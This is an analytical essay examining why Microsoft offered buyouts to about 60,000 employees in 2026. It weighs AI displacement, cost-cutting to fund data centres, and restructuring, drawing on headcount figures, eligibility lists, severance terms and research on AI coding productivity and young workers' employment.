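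The slow growth of Microsoft's operating expenses gives this version some support. The $2 billion difference in the September quarter would come to $8 billion if repeated for a year, which is close to the yearly rise in depreciation. Savings of that size would be large enough to matter to profit, though small compared with $170 billion of capital expenditure.

It's harder to show that Microsoft held these costs down to pay for AI. Since Microsoft can sell more without hiring in proportion, its operating expenses tend to shrink as a share of revenue when it grows quickly. That share fell by 2.6 percentage points between the September quarters of 2024 and 2025, before Microsoft had made either buyout offer, and by about 2.2 points in the following year. The layoffs of 2025 may explain some of the decline, but it didn't speed up when the buyouts began.

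Operating expenses have also continued to rise in dollars, and were about $0.9 billion higher in the September 2026 quarter than a year earlier. Hood expects them to grow 9% in the December quarter, including an estimated charge for the exit offer. She attributed the recent growth to research computing and "talent". If Microsoft is paying more for people with scarce skills, its total pay bill could be rising while its headcount falls. Its published results don't include a payroll figure, so this can't be checked.

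The October results show that operating expenses fell by 3% in the part of Microsoft that sells Windows, devices and games, and rose by 10% in the part that sells cloud computing, Copilot and other business software. Microsoft attributed the fall to Xbox, where it had made many of its July layoffs. Some of the money saved on games may have helped to pay for AI research, including researchers' salaries.

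## The case that Microsoft is reshaping its workforce, as it says

Microsoft says its business is changing and it needs people in different jobs. If that is right, the company will end up with nearly as many employees as before, doing different work. Its executives have given versions of this explanation since July.

### What the executives said

Coleman made this case most fully in her July memo about the layoffs. She told staff that the company had to change its work and organisation because customers' needs and "the business models that serve them" were shifting. She denied that AI was replacing the eliminated roles and warned that "other parts of our business will need to make similar changes". Microsoft later offered the buyout to several parts of the company that were largely unaffected by the July cuts.

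Her October memo was vaguer. In a passage that OPB quoted, she wrote that the offer gave people who were thinking of leaving "a new choice" and gave their organisations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs". She did not mention AI, as Millward pointed out.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune, "We want the right talent in the right places." The company also wanted "engaged talent" that would help it move quickly. John reported that Microsoft did not intend to make its workforce much smaller, which is consistent with Amy Hood telling staff that she expected very few people to leave.

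In November Satya Nadella talked mostly about choice. Arshad reported that he told the DealBook Summit the buyout was meant to make sure everyone felt "they had agency in making choices". Constantin reported that he told Orosz people could move into roles that made long-term economic sense for them, many of them inside Microsoft. In AGI 2050's account of the same interview, Nadella said Microsoft wanted to give people more say because the way it puts teams together had changed.

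### What those statements rule out

Coleman's denial in July covered only the roles Microsoft eliminated that day, so it can't settle why the company made another offer in October. The spokesperson's October denial covers the exit offer, but its wording is looser.

Nadella's explanation is also consistent with AI being an indirect cause. Suppose a product team has eight engineers and two people who test the product and talk to customers. Once agents write most of the code, the team needs four engineers and six people to check the results and work with customers. It still has ten members, so Microsoft could truthfully call this a reorganisation, but AI has eliminated four engineering jobs. Whether anyone loses work depends on whether those four engineers can do the new jobs and want them.

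Microsoft doesn't deny in any of these statements that it wants to save money. "Changing needs" could include the need for a smaller budget. The spokesperson came closest to a denial by saying that the company didn't intend a much smaller workforce. A few departures can't save much, but a company can also reduce its wage bill without cutting jobs, by filling vacancies with lower-paid employees. In April the employment lawyer Moran suggested to Fortune that employers may find their staff are doing "jobs they need, maybe at prices that are too high".

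Microsoft has slowed its junior hiring, so it doesn't seem to be replacing experienced engineers with beginners. It could still be moving jobs to countries where pay is lower, and a steady worldwide headcount would not show that.

### Hiring during layoffs

Joseph Phillips, the Seattle University economist, gave John the best argument for believing Microsoft's explanation. The company grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024. It has since announced about 20,000 layoffs, yet by his estimate it still has close to 220,000 employees. "In other words, they have been hiring while they have been laying people off," he said. If Microsoft had wanted to become much smaller, those layoffs should have shrunk it more by now.

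Microsoft's annual reports support his figures. The table uses the totals that HCAMag took from those reports for 2021 to 2025. The 2020 figure is derived from Azhar's calculation that Microsoft added 58,000 people in the two years to June 2022.

| End of June | Employees | Change over the year | Layoffs of 5,000 or more announced that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 144,000 | | |
| 2020 | 163,000 | +19,000 | none |
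| 2021 | 181,000 | +18,000 | none |
| 2022 | 221,000 | +40,000 | none |
| 2023 | 221,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 228,000 | +7,000 | none |
| 2025 | 228,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 2026 | 223,000 | −5,000 | 9,000 |

Microsoft laid off 10,000 people in fiscal 2023 but finished the year with as many employees as it had at the start, because as many people joined as left. The number of layoffs alone therefore doesn't show whether the workforce shrank.

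Phillips's figure of 20,000 seems to include the 4,800 roles that Microsoft eliminated in July 2026, after the latest headcount in the table. That leaves about 15,000 layoffs in the two years to June 2026, during which headcount fell by 5,000. So about 10,000 more people joined than left for reasons other than layoffs. Microsoft must also have replaced many of those who left. If 5% of its staff resigned or retired each year, which is only an illustrative rate, it would have had to hire more than 30,000 people over the two years.

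Some of the earlier growth came from acquisitions. Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023, which added thousands of employees in fiscal 2024. These acquisitions matter more to Phillips's account of the growth up to 2024 than to his point about the years since.

Neither kind of figure includes redeployment, which means moving an employee to another job in the same company. Someone who moves from Windows to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, has neither left nor joined the company. Microsoft redeployed at least 4,000 employees in the year to July, nearly 2% of its workforce. Coleman said 500 of them had moved that month, about one for every ten roles Microsoft was eliminating.

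These moves are the most direct evidence that Microsoft is reshaping its workforce, though people routinely change jobs within large companies. Coleman did not say how many of the 4,000 would otherwise have lost their jobs.

### Did Microsoft hire too many people?

Phillips's starting point suggests that the cuts may be Microsoft still correcting mistakes it made when it hired very quickly during the pandemic. Azhar disagrees, arguing that the company absorbed those recruits long ago, because its headcount has hardly grown in four years while its sales have risen sharply. He also points out that the exit offer isn't aimed at people who joined during the pandemic.

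His first point is persuasive for the company as a whole, but even with a steady headcount, Microsoft could have, for example, too many people working on Windows and too few on Azure. His point about eligibility is weaker, because a manager whose team hired ten people too many in 2021 might be just as happy to lose ten who joined in 2010.

The headcount figures are good evidence that Microsoft has not been shrinking fast, but they are less helpful for explaining why its workforce stopped growing. Headcount would also stay steady while sales rose if AI were absorbing the extra work, or if managers were limiting hiring to protect profits.

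Microsoft expects its headcount to fall again this fiscal year. If 3,000 people accept the exit offer, it and the July cuts would together remove 7,800 people, or 3.5% of the June headcount, before any hiring. Microsoft would still have about 215,000 employees, far more than in 2021. A reduction of that size would be consistent with a reorganisation, but a much larger one would be hard to reconcile with the company's account.

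### Weak businesses and new ones

Microsoft has reasons to cut some jobs even if AI can't do them. Its revenue from devices and from Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 22% in the September quarter from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Revenue from Xbox content and services fell 2%. Revenue in the part of the company that includes both businesses fell 3%, to $15.5 billion, while revenue in the part that sells cloud computing and business software grew 25%, to $76.8 billion. It would make sense to move people from the shrinking part to the growing one.

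Lower sales don't necessarily mean less work, though. Windows needs about as many engineers whether PC makers install 50 million copies or 40 million. When sales fall, the same engineers cost more per copy, and managers may decide the product no longer justifies so large a team. Microsoft would then be cutting costs, but for a reason that could have arisen even if it had never built an AI data centre. One bad quarter is also limited evidence of a lasting decline, since the comparison depends on how strong sales were a year earlier.

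In game development, a cancelled project can leave a whole team without work. Coleman wrote in July that Microsoft was restructuring Xbox for "long-term success" and would transfer four studios to new management, partly to keep their projects going. If the studios' staff move to another employer, they will still have jobs, but Microsoft's headcount will fall.

The Frontier Company, the new division that places engineers with customers, is an example of demand moving the other way. Microsoft announced it about a week before the July layoffs. CRN, the trade publication that Millward writes for, reported that Microsoft was putting $2.5 billion into it. A customer that once needed a sales representative to renew its licences may now want an engineer in its offices for several months. The representative could then lose their job even though no software can do it. AI would still be part of the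 reason, because without AI the customer wouldn't need the engineer.

The new division may help explain the July cuts in Microsoft's commercial business, but it does not explain the exit offer, because that business reportedly did not take part. Weak sales of Windows and games are more relevant to the offer, since staff in both businesses could take it. But staff in finance and human resources could take it too, and they also serve the parts of Microsoft that are growing quickly.

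### Reasons to doubt the explanation

Microsoft would have good reason to talk about "the right talent" even if it had other motives. Telling employees that AI had taken their colleagues' jobs would frighten them, and telling them that the company needed the wages for data centres would anger them. Marketplace's *Why companies offer buyouts versus layoffs* (2026) says a buyout also protects a company's reputation better than layoffs do, because it shifts responsibility to the people who choose to leave. It also states as fact that Microsoft wants to cut costs and offset its AI investments. The Seattle Times reporter Alex Halverson, quoted in Tsai's *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (2026), wrote that the company was trying "to control its labor costs while avoiding layoffs".

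But Microsoft sells AI tools to other employers, so it gives up a sales pitch when it denies that they made thousands of its own staff unnecessary. Hood also told the whole staff to expect very few departures. Others can check that forecast, so making it would be risky if she were counting on 18,000.

Inviting 60,000 people to leave also seems a strange way to make a small adjustment. Dare Obasanjo, a technology commentator whose posts Tsai collected, called it a "huge hit to morale" to be among the people the company had in effect said it could do without. He also thinks Microsoft needs 18,000 of them to go and will lay people off if they don't, but he, like Millward, reached his figure by assuming that uptake will match the spring's.

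Low uptake can explain why Microsoft asked so many people. If 5% of employees accept a typical buyout, a company that wants 3,000 volunteers has to ask 60,000 people. This explains the scale of the offer only if Microsoft wanted about 3,000 departures. The spokesperson said the company expected that number but didn't call it a goal.

The size of the offer also creates a risk that far more people will accept than Microsoft expects. Azhar thinks making such an offer takes "extraordinary confidence" in how lean the company can be. That confidence would be less remarkable if Microsoft is as sure as it sounds that nearly everyone will stay.

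A buyout is an imprecise way to put people in the right jobs. It can't move anyone to another team, and at best it frees a salary that Microsoft can spend on someone else.

On the other hand, employees often know better than their managers when they are in the wrong job. Tsai quotes an anonymous comment from a former Microsoft employee who resigned in June after eight years. The commenter described constant reorganisations and work that didn't suit their abilities, and said they had done very little in their last six months. A buyout could be good for both sides in such a case, and no manager would have to identify the employee first. The same person had applied to several other teams without success, so moving within Microsoft may be harder than Nadella suggests. One anonymous comment can't show how common either problem is.

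Another story from Obasanjo fits Microsoft's account less well. He wrote that a manager had advised an employee with top performance ratings to take the spring retirement program. If many managers gave such advice, they may have cared more about the number of departures than about who left. But this manager may have thought the terms were too good to refuse.

Obasanjo's prediction of layoffs should be easier to check. He says Microsoft had already cut hundreds more jobs in September. If few people accept the exit offer and Microsoft then lays off thousands from the same teams, it will be hard to argue that the company wanted only a small adjustment.

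## What the choice of teams and the terms of the offer suggest

Microsoft's executives have explained the buyout offer only in general terms, but the company's choices about which teams were eligible and how much to pay give some indication of what it wanted.

### What each reading predicts

| | Displacement reading | Funding reading | Restructuring reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible teams | Those whose work AI does best | Expensive teams that bring in little revenue | Those whose business is shrinking or changing |
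| Terms | Rich enough to clear the surplus staff | Rich enough for large savings, but quick to pay back | Modest |
| Departures wanted | About one for each job AI has taken over | Many, especially among the highly paid | A few thousand |
| Vacated posts | Stay empty | Stay empty, or go to cheaper staff | Refilled, or swapped for jobs in other teams |

These predictions are loose. For example, if Microsoft is cutting ahead of automation it expects in a year or two, it might want only a few people to leave now. Different readings could also be true of different teams, because the head of each organisation decided whether to take part. The head of Xbox may have wanted a smaller team for reasons that had nothing to do with finance or human resources (HR).

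### Which teams could have the offer

Microsoft has confirmed more about who is excluded from the offer than about who is eligible. *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company said its sales organisation, some engineering groups and some corporate functions were not taking part. John reported that a spokesperson also said some data centre, sales and marketing employees were not eligible.

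The names of the participating teams all come from unnamed sources. One gave Reuters a list, others gave The Verge a slightly different one, and Bloomberg published one similar to Reuters'. The overlap makes the lists more credible, though the reporters may have talked to the same people.

| Team | In or out | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Out | Microsoft |
| Some data centre staff | Out | Microsoft |
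| Marketing | Out, at least in part | Microsoft, for some staff; unnamed sources, for the whole team |
| Security | Out | Unnamed sources (Reuters, The Verge) |
| Quantum computing | Out | Unnamed sources (The Verge) |
| Copilot, Windows + Devices, Xbox, finance, HR | In | Unnamed sources (Reuters, The Verge) |
| AI experiences | In | Unnamed source (Reuters) |
| CoreAI, which builds AI tools for software developers | In | Unnamed sources (The Verge) |

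John thinks the exclusions roughly show who Microsoft wants to keep, namely the people who build and run its data centres, sell to businesses and protect customers from hackers. That seems right, but all three readings could explain why it wants to keep data centre staff. Much of their work is physical, so AI can't do it. Microsoft also needs them to build the infrastructure that it is supposedly cutting payroll to pay for, and their part of the company is growing.

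The exclusion of sales staff is a little more informative. Microsoft executives have said that AI makes its salespeople more productive, so if AI were replacing workers, at least some of them should have received the offer. Their exclusion is easier to explain if Microsoft was cutting payroll to pay for AI infrastructure, since a company trying to protect its profits wouldn't pay the people who bring in revenue to leave.

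A more mundane explanation may be that Microsoft avoids offering buyouts to salespeople, whatever the reason for the buyout. It also excluded employees on sales incentive plans from the spring retirement program, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that, on paper, this protected account managers. A customer negotiating a contract will notice if its account manager leaves. Coleman's October memo listed "customer commitments" among the reasons participation varied.

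### The teams that fit badly

Marketing's exclusion from the offer is hard to explain under either reading. AI can write advertising copy, make images and analyse campaigns, so marketing should have been near the top of the list if AI was replacing workers. It is also one of the easier budgets to cut when a company wants to save money quickly, as the funding reading assumes. But the exclusion doesn't rule out either reading. Microsoft has confirmed only that some marketing staff are ineligible, and the head of marketing may have already made cuts or may prefer to choose who goes.

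Leaving quantum computing researchers out of the offer is a problem mainly for the view that Microsoft cut payroll to pay for AI infrastructure. Their research costs money now and may not earn much for years, so if Microsoft were looking for savings wherever revenue was low, it would have had reason to include them. But few people have their skills, and Microsoft could struggle to replace even a handful of them.

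Microsoft also made the offer to people who build Copilot, its AI assistant and one of the products it most wants to grow. Slow sales may be one reason. According to Allwork.Space, just over 3% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or about 14 million, had adopted the paid Copilot as of April. Managers who are disappointed with a product may want to change the team even if they plan to spend more on the product, which would fit the restructuring reading.

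The displacement reading can also explain the choice of Copilot. People who build AI agents are probably among their heaviest users, and Nadella's favourite example of a small team, Cowork, works on a closely related product. If agents have reduced the number of developers Microsoft needs anywhere, they have probably done so at Copilot. The funding reading explains the choice less well, because Hood has told investors that Microsoft is spending more on AI talent, and it would be odd to save on AI engineers to pay for AI.

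The inclusion of finance and HR does little to help choose between the three readings, because it fits all of them. Much of their work is routine and done on a computer, which makes it a plausible target for automation. They bring in no revenue of their own, which makes them a plausible place to cut payroll. And when Microsoft changes the size of its product teams, it may need different numbers of people to handle those teams' budgets and hiring.

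Windows and Xbox fit the restructuring reading most easily because both have falling revenue. Xbox had already lost 1,600 employees in the summer, when GeekWire reported that more layoffs were likely (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*). Some Xbox managers may have welcomed the offer as a way to make cuts they were already planning. But a company that wanted savings to spend on AI would also start with weak businesses, so these two teams don't rule out the funding reading.

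The list of teams fits the restructuring explanation slightly better than the others, partly because that explanation predicts so little. Almost any team could have "changing needs", and Microsoft's explanation would have sounded just as plausible if the company had included marketing and left out Copilot.

### Who accepts a buyout

A buyout tends to attract people who have good job options elsewhere. Suppose two engineers each value another year at Microsoft at $300,000. One could earn $280,000 elsewhere and the other $200,000. Without severance, both stay. If Microsoft offers each of them $30,000 to leave, the first would be $10,000 better off leaving and the second would still be $70,000 worse off. Microsoft loses the engineer whom other employers value more. Economists call this adverse selection. When an employer makes everyone the same offer, the people who accept it may be the ones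 it least wants to lose.

People who are doing badly at work may also accept. An engineer who expects to be fired has no secure job to give up, so even a small payment can be attractive. Moran, the employment lawyer, named both groups, along with people who want a change, in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026). She was speaking from experience and didn't estimate the size of each group. She added that employees can use the waiting period to look for another job before they decide. Microsoft gave its staff more than six weeks, enough time for a strong candidate to do some interviews.

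An employer can try to influence who leaves. When Google offered buyouts to some US teams in 2025, Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote in a memo to staff who were excited about their work and performing well, "I really (really!) hope you don't take this!" He described the offer as an exit for people who disagreed with the strategy, lacked energy for their work or were struggling to meet expectations.

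Microsoft's published memo is more neutral. Coleman addressed it to employees who "may be considering a future outside the company", which could describe strong engineers as well as weak ones. Managers may have been more direct in private. Microsoft can also make a counter-offer to someone it wants to keep, but only if it finds out before that person signs.

### Would a company that knew which jobs AI had replaced use a buyout?

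Suppose AI has taken over the work of 40 particular people on a team of 100. The manager offers the whole team a buyout, and 5% accept. If the leavers are a random sample, two of the five come from the 40 jobs that AI now does. The manager has to replace the other three and still has 38 people without enough work. A layoff would have covered all 40, and Microsoft has experience with layoffs, having carried out several rounds since 2023.

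A supporter of the displacement reading could reply that layoffs cost a company more than severance pay, partly because workers may sue. People who accept a buyout usually sign away their right to sue, and those who stay don't see colleagues forced out. A company might accept a slower and less accurate method to avoid these problems. It could deal with the remaining 38 by not replacing people who resign.

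A better reply is that AI may not replace particular people at all. Suppose it makes each of 100 similar engineers about 5% more productive. The team could then do the same work with 95 people, but nobody could say which five jobs AI had replaced, because it would have done a little of everyone's work. A buyout open to the whole team would suit this situation, since any five engineers could leave, and Microsoft's forecast of under 5% uptake would be about the right size.

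This version of the displacement reading fits the design of the offer much better, but it is a more modest claim than "replaced by AI" suggests, because it concerns one job in twenty. It also does not yet explain why Microsoft would use the extra productivity to employ fewer engineers instead of building more software.

### What standard severance implies

Deutscher notes that people who volunteer to leave usually get better terms than those who lose their jobs in an ordinary restructuring. Microsoft is offering its volunteers the same package it gives people it lays off.

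This weakens one of the main reasons to accept. Consider an employee who wants to stay but thinks there is an even chance of a layoff in the spring. If she takes the buyout, she gets severance and leaves in December. If she waits and Microsoft lays her off, she gets the same severance in the spring, plus several months' salary. If it doesn't lay her off, she keeps her job. On money alone, waiting is better for her, however likely she thinks a layoff is.

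She might still leave for other reasons. Microsoft could make its severance less generous, or lay off thousands of people at once, leaving her to compete with them for the same jobs. Some people would also give up money to stop worrying. But an employer that wanted to use fear of layoffs to get many people to resign would normally pay volunteers more.

The amounts are also small for many employees. According to Deutscher, Business Insider reported that staff at level 64 or below get one week's pay for every six months of service and those at levels 65 to 67 get two. The planning firm Avier, whose figures Ingham used, gave only the higher rate. If Business Insider is right, someone with five years at Microsoft would get ten weeks' pay at level 64 and 20 weeks' at level 65. Stock would keep vesting for six to 12 months.

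That difference makes the offer more attractive to senior employees, whose departures would save the most money. This is only weak support for the funding reading, because Microsoft says it is using its standard severance, so it probably didn't design the formula with this offer in mind.

Microsoft had made a more generous offer in the spring. It covered the full cost of health insurance for the first year of retirement, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*, and about 30% of those eligible accepted. If the company had wanted 18,000 people to leave, that recent experience gave it good reason to offer more than standard severance in October, but it chose not to.

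The terms are good evidence that Microsoft wanted few employees to leave through this offer, which counts against the idea that the buyout itself saves a lot of money for AI infrastructure. They are weaker evidence of how many employees Microsoft wants by next summer. Because volunteers and laid-off staff get the same package, Microsoft could see how many people leave in December and then lay off more at no extra cost per person. A company anxious to avoid layoffs might have offered volunteers more.

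Some of the departures won't save as much as they seem to, either. If 5% of the eligible employees would have resigned over the next year anyway, that is 3,000 people, the most Microsoft expects to accept the offer. Those who were already planning to leave have the best reason to take the money. Suppose half of 3,000 leavers would have resigned during the year, on average six months later. At $300,000 a year each, the first full year's saving falls from $900 million to $675 million, and Microsoft pays severance to 1,500 people who would have left without it.

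This would be a poor bargain for a company that mainly wanted to save money. It makes more sense if managers want to know soon who is staying so they can plan their teams for the new year.

### Will Microsoft refill the posts?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have said whether it will keep the posts that leavers vacate. Coleman's October memo promised to help people build new skills and, "where it makes sense", find other jobs in the company. That could mean some employees will move into the vacated posts, but she didn't commit to keeping those posts.

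Other companies have been clearer. Meta announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs to improve efficiency and offset its AI spending, and that it would leave 6,000 open roles unfilled, Munis reported.

The closest Microsoft has come to saying whether it will refill these jobs is its forecast, which GeekWire reported in the spring, that headcount would fall again in fiscal 2027. This suggests that it won't refill every job that people leave this year. But it eliminated 4,800 roles in July, the first month of that fiscal year, so it could fill all 3,000 posts that might become vacant in December and still end the year with fewer employees than it had at the start.

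Even when outsiders can see which posts Microsoft has refilled, they will need to know where the new jobs are and who was hired. Replacing a job in Redmond with one in Hyderabad at a third of the pay would support the view that Microsoft cut payroll to pay for AI infrastructure, while closing a post in Windows and opening one in security would support the company's own account.

A manager may leave a post empty for three months because of a hiring freeze and then fill it in April. Microsoft's next annual headcount, for the end of June 2027, will allow more time for such delayed hiring than any figure published in January, but it will cover the whole company. Unless Microsoft publishes figures by team, evidence about individual teams will have to come from job advertisements and employees' own accounts.

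## What research shows about AI substituting for office and software workers

Researchers have measured how AI tools changed programmers' output, including at Microsoft, and how hiring changed at many other employers. Most of the recent estimates show that programmers produce more with AI. The measured effects on employment are much smaller and fall mainly on people in their early twenties.

### Why saving time need not remove a job

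Suppose 100 engineers build 100 features a year, and an AI tool lets each of them build 25% more. Their employer could get the same 100 features from 80 engineers. But each feature costs less to build, so managers may want more of them. If they want 125, they still need all 100 engineers, and if they want 140, they have to hire 12 more.

Some parts of a company have more use for extra output than others. Customers might buy more software if Microsoft improves it faster, but a payroll department has a fixed number of people to pay. The same AI tool could therefore reduce the number of payroll clerks while leaving the number of engineers unchanged.

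Saving time on one task also increases output less when other work causes delays. If AI halves the time it takes to write a feature but code reviewers are already busy, the finished code waits for review and the team releases little more than before.

An employer that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who resign. If 8% of a team of 100 leave each year and none are replaced, the team falls below 80 within three years without any layoffs. Economists looking for AI's effects therefore have to measure hiring as well as layoffs.

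### Trials of AI coding tools

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot between September 2022 and April 2023, giving access to about half of 1,746 developers. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using Copilot led developers to complete 27% more pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a colleague reviews before it is added to a program, and researchers often treat it as a unit of finished work.

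The 27% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 53%. Only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and Microsoft ended the trial early because people in the control group wanted the tool too. Combining the trial with others at Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gives a similar average of 26%. Less experienced developers gained more. The researchers found no sign that code quality at Microsoft got worse.

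METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result with newer tools. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2026) reported in an update that the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers would.

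METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits worked about 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain, and AI could have slowed either group by up to 9%.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. It now believes AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to what Microsoft's engineers can do today.

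The research most relevant to the buyout offer comes from Microsoft's own staff. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, after Microsoft gave them access to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which developers instruct from a command line. The researchers estimate that engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted through the four months. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that.

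Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random. Engineers who already wrote a lot of code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, as were those whose colleagues used it, so part of the increase could reflect differences between people or teams. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that merged pull requests don't measure the value they deliver. They surveyed 609 people who had attended an internal event about the agents. Some said they spent the saved time on documentation, prototypes and tools for their team, which suggests that at least part of the gain went into more work.

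### More code, but not as much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The first offered autocomplete, the second could edit code alongside the developer, and the third could complete a task unattended. The table shows the estimated output of developers who adopted all three, compared with their output without them.

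| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues think releases grew less because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other.

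A simple version of their model shows how tightly such a bottleneck can limit output. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing it, both starting at 1 and mattering equally:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code (C) and the amount of review (H) stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. To get much more software, the company needs more reviewers or AI that can take over the reviewing.

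Demirer and colleagues compared each developer with a similar one from the year before, so other changes during that year could have affected their results. They also had no data on software that companies build for internal use, or on most business software, and business software is much of what Microsoft makes. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores they checked, but total use of new apps did not.

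These studies are hard to compare because researchers define productivity in so many ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting.

### What "AI exposure" measures

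Few economists can see what AI does inside each company, so many sort occupations by exposure, which is how much AI could do or speed up their tasks. One widely used measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which count fully and two as half, would have an exposure of 50%. This doesn't mean that AI could do half the jobs in that occupation, or that any employer has tried to use it that way.

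The Anthropic Economic Index instead records which tasks people use Claude for, and whether they mostly ask it to do the task or to help them do it. These data are closer to what happens at work, but they cover only one company's AI models.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing some kinds of employment comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares workers of similar ages.

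From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. That left the exposed jobs with 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

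Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, while young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose those jobs.

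The employment declines were largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This makes it more likely that AI at least partly caused the declines.

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring even without AI. But when the researchers adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points, and it persisted when they left out technology firms. The hiring boom does explain some of the decline. Relative to the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below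 their pre-pandemic level.

Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference, halving the gap to about nine points. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment would remove part of AI's real effect.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP sample but about two points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so it may reflect companies like Microsoft better than the economy as a whole. In a summary of their revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they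 can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

Remote work is another possible cause, because junior staff may be harder to train from a distance. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that job advertisements for junior staff in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior staff. But this difference emerged in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and the jobs' suitability for remote work accounted for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the payroll data and still found a gap of about 15 points. Advertisements and payrolls measure different things, because companies can advertise jobs they never fill and fill others without advertising.

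The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce is changing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gimbel and others at the Lab as further evidence that jobs exposed to AI haven't declined widely. Such tracking could easily miss a fall in employment among 22-year-olds, because older workers in the same occupations far outnumber them.

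### Did firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) compares firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. It uses the online profiles of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

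Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, but six quarters later it had fallen about 9% behind. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The gap arose mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, and their advertisements for junior jobs increasingly omitted tasks that AI could do.

Hosseini and Lichtinger explain that AI can reduce the number of juniors a firm needs, even though the least experienced developers gained the most in the Copilot trials. It can take over the simplest junior tasks and also make juniors faster at the rest. Juniors could make up for this by taking on harder work, but the researchers found little sign of that in the advertisements.

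Firms that adopted AI are larger than other firms and may have cut junior hiring for another reason. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether unexpected changes in interest rates affected junior staff at adopters differently, and found no evidence that they did. They also found a decline of about 9% when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes anything that affects both groups equally. But this comparison doesn't remove the effect of a hiring freeze, which hurts beginners much more than people who already have jobs.

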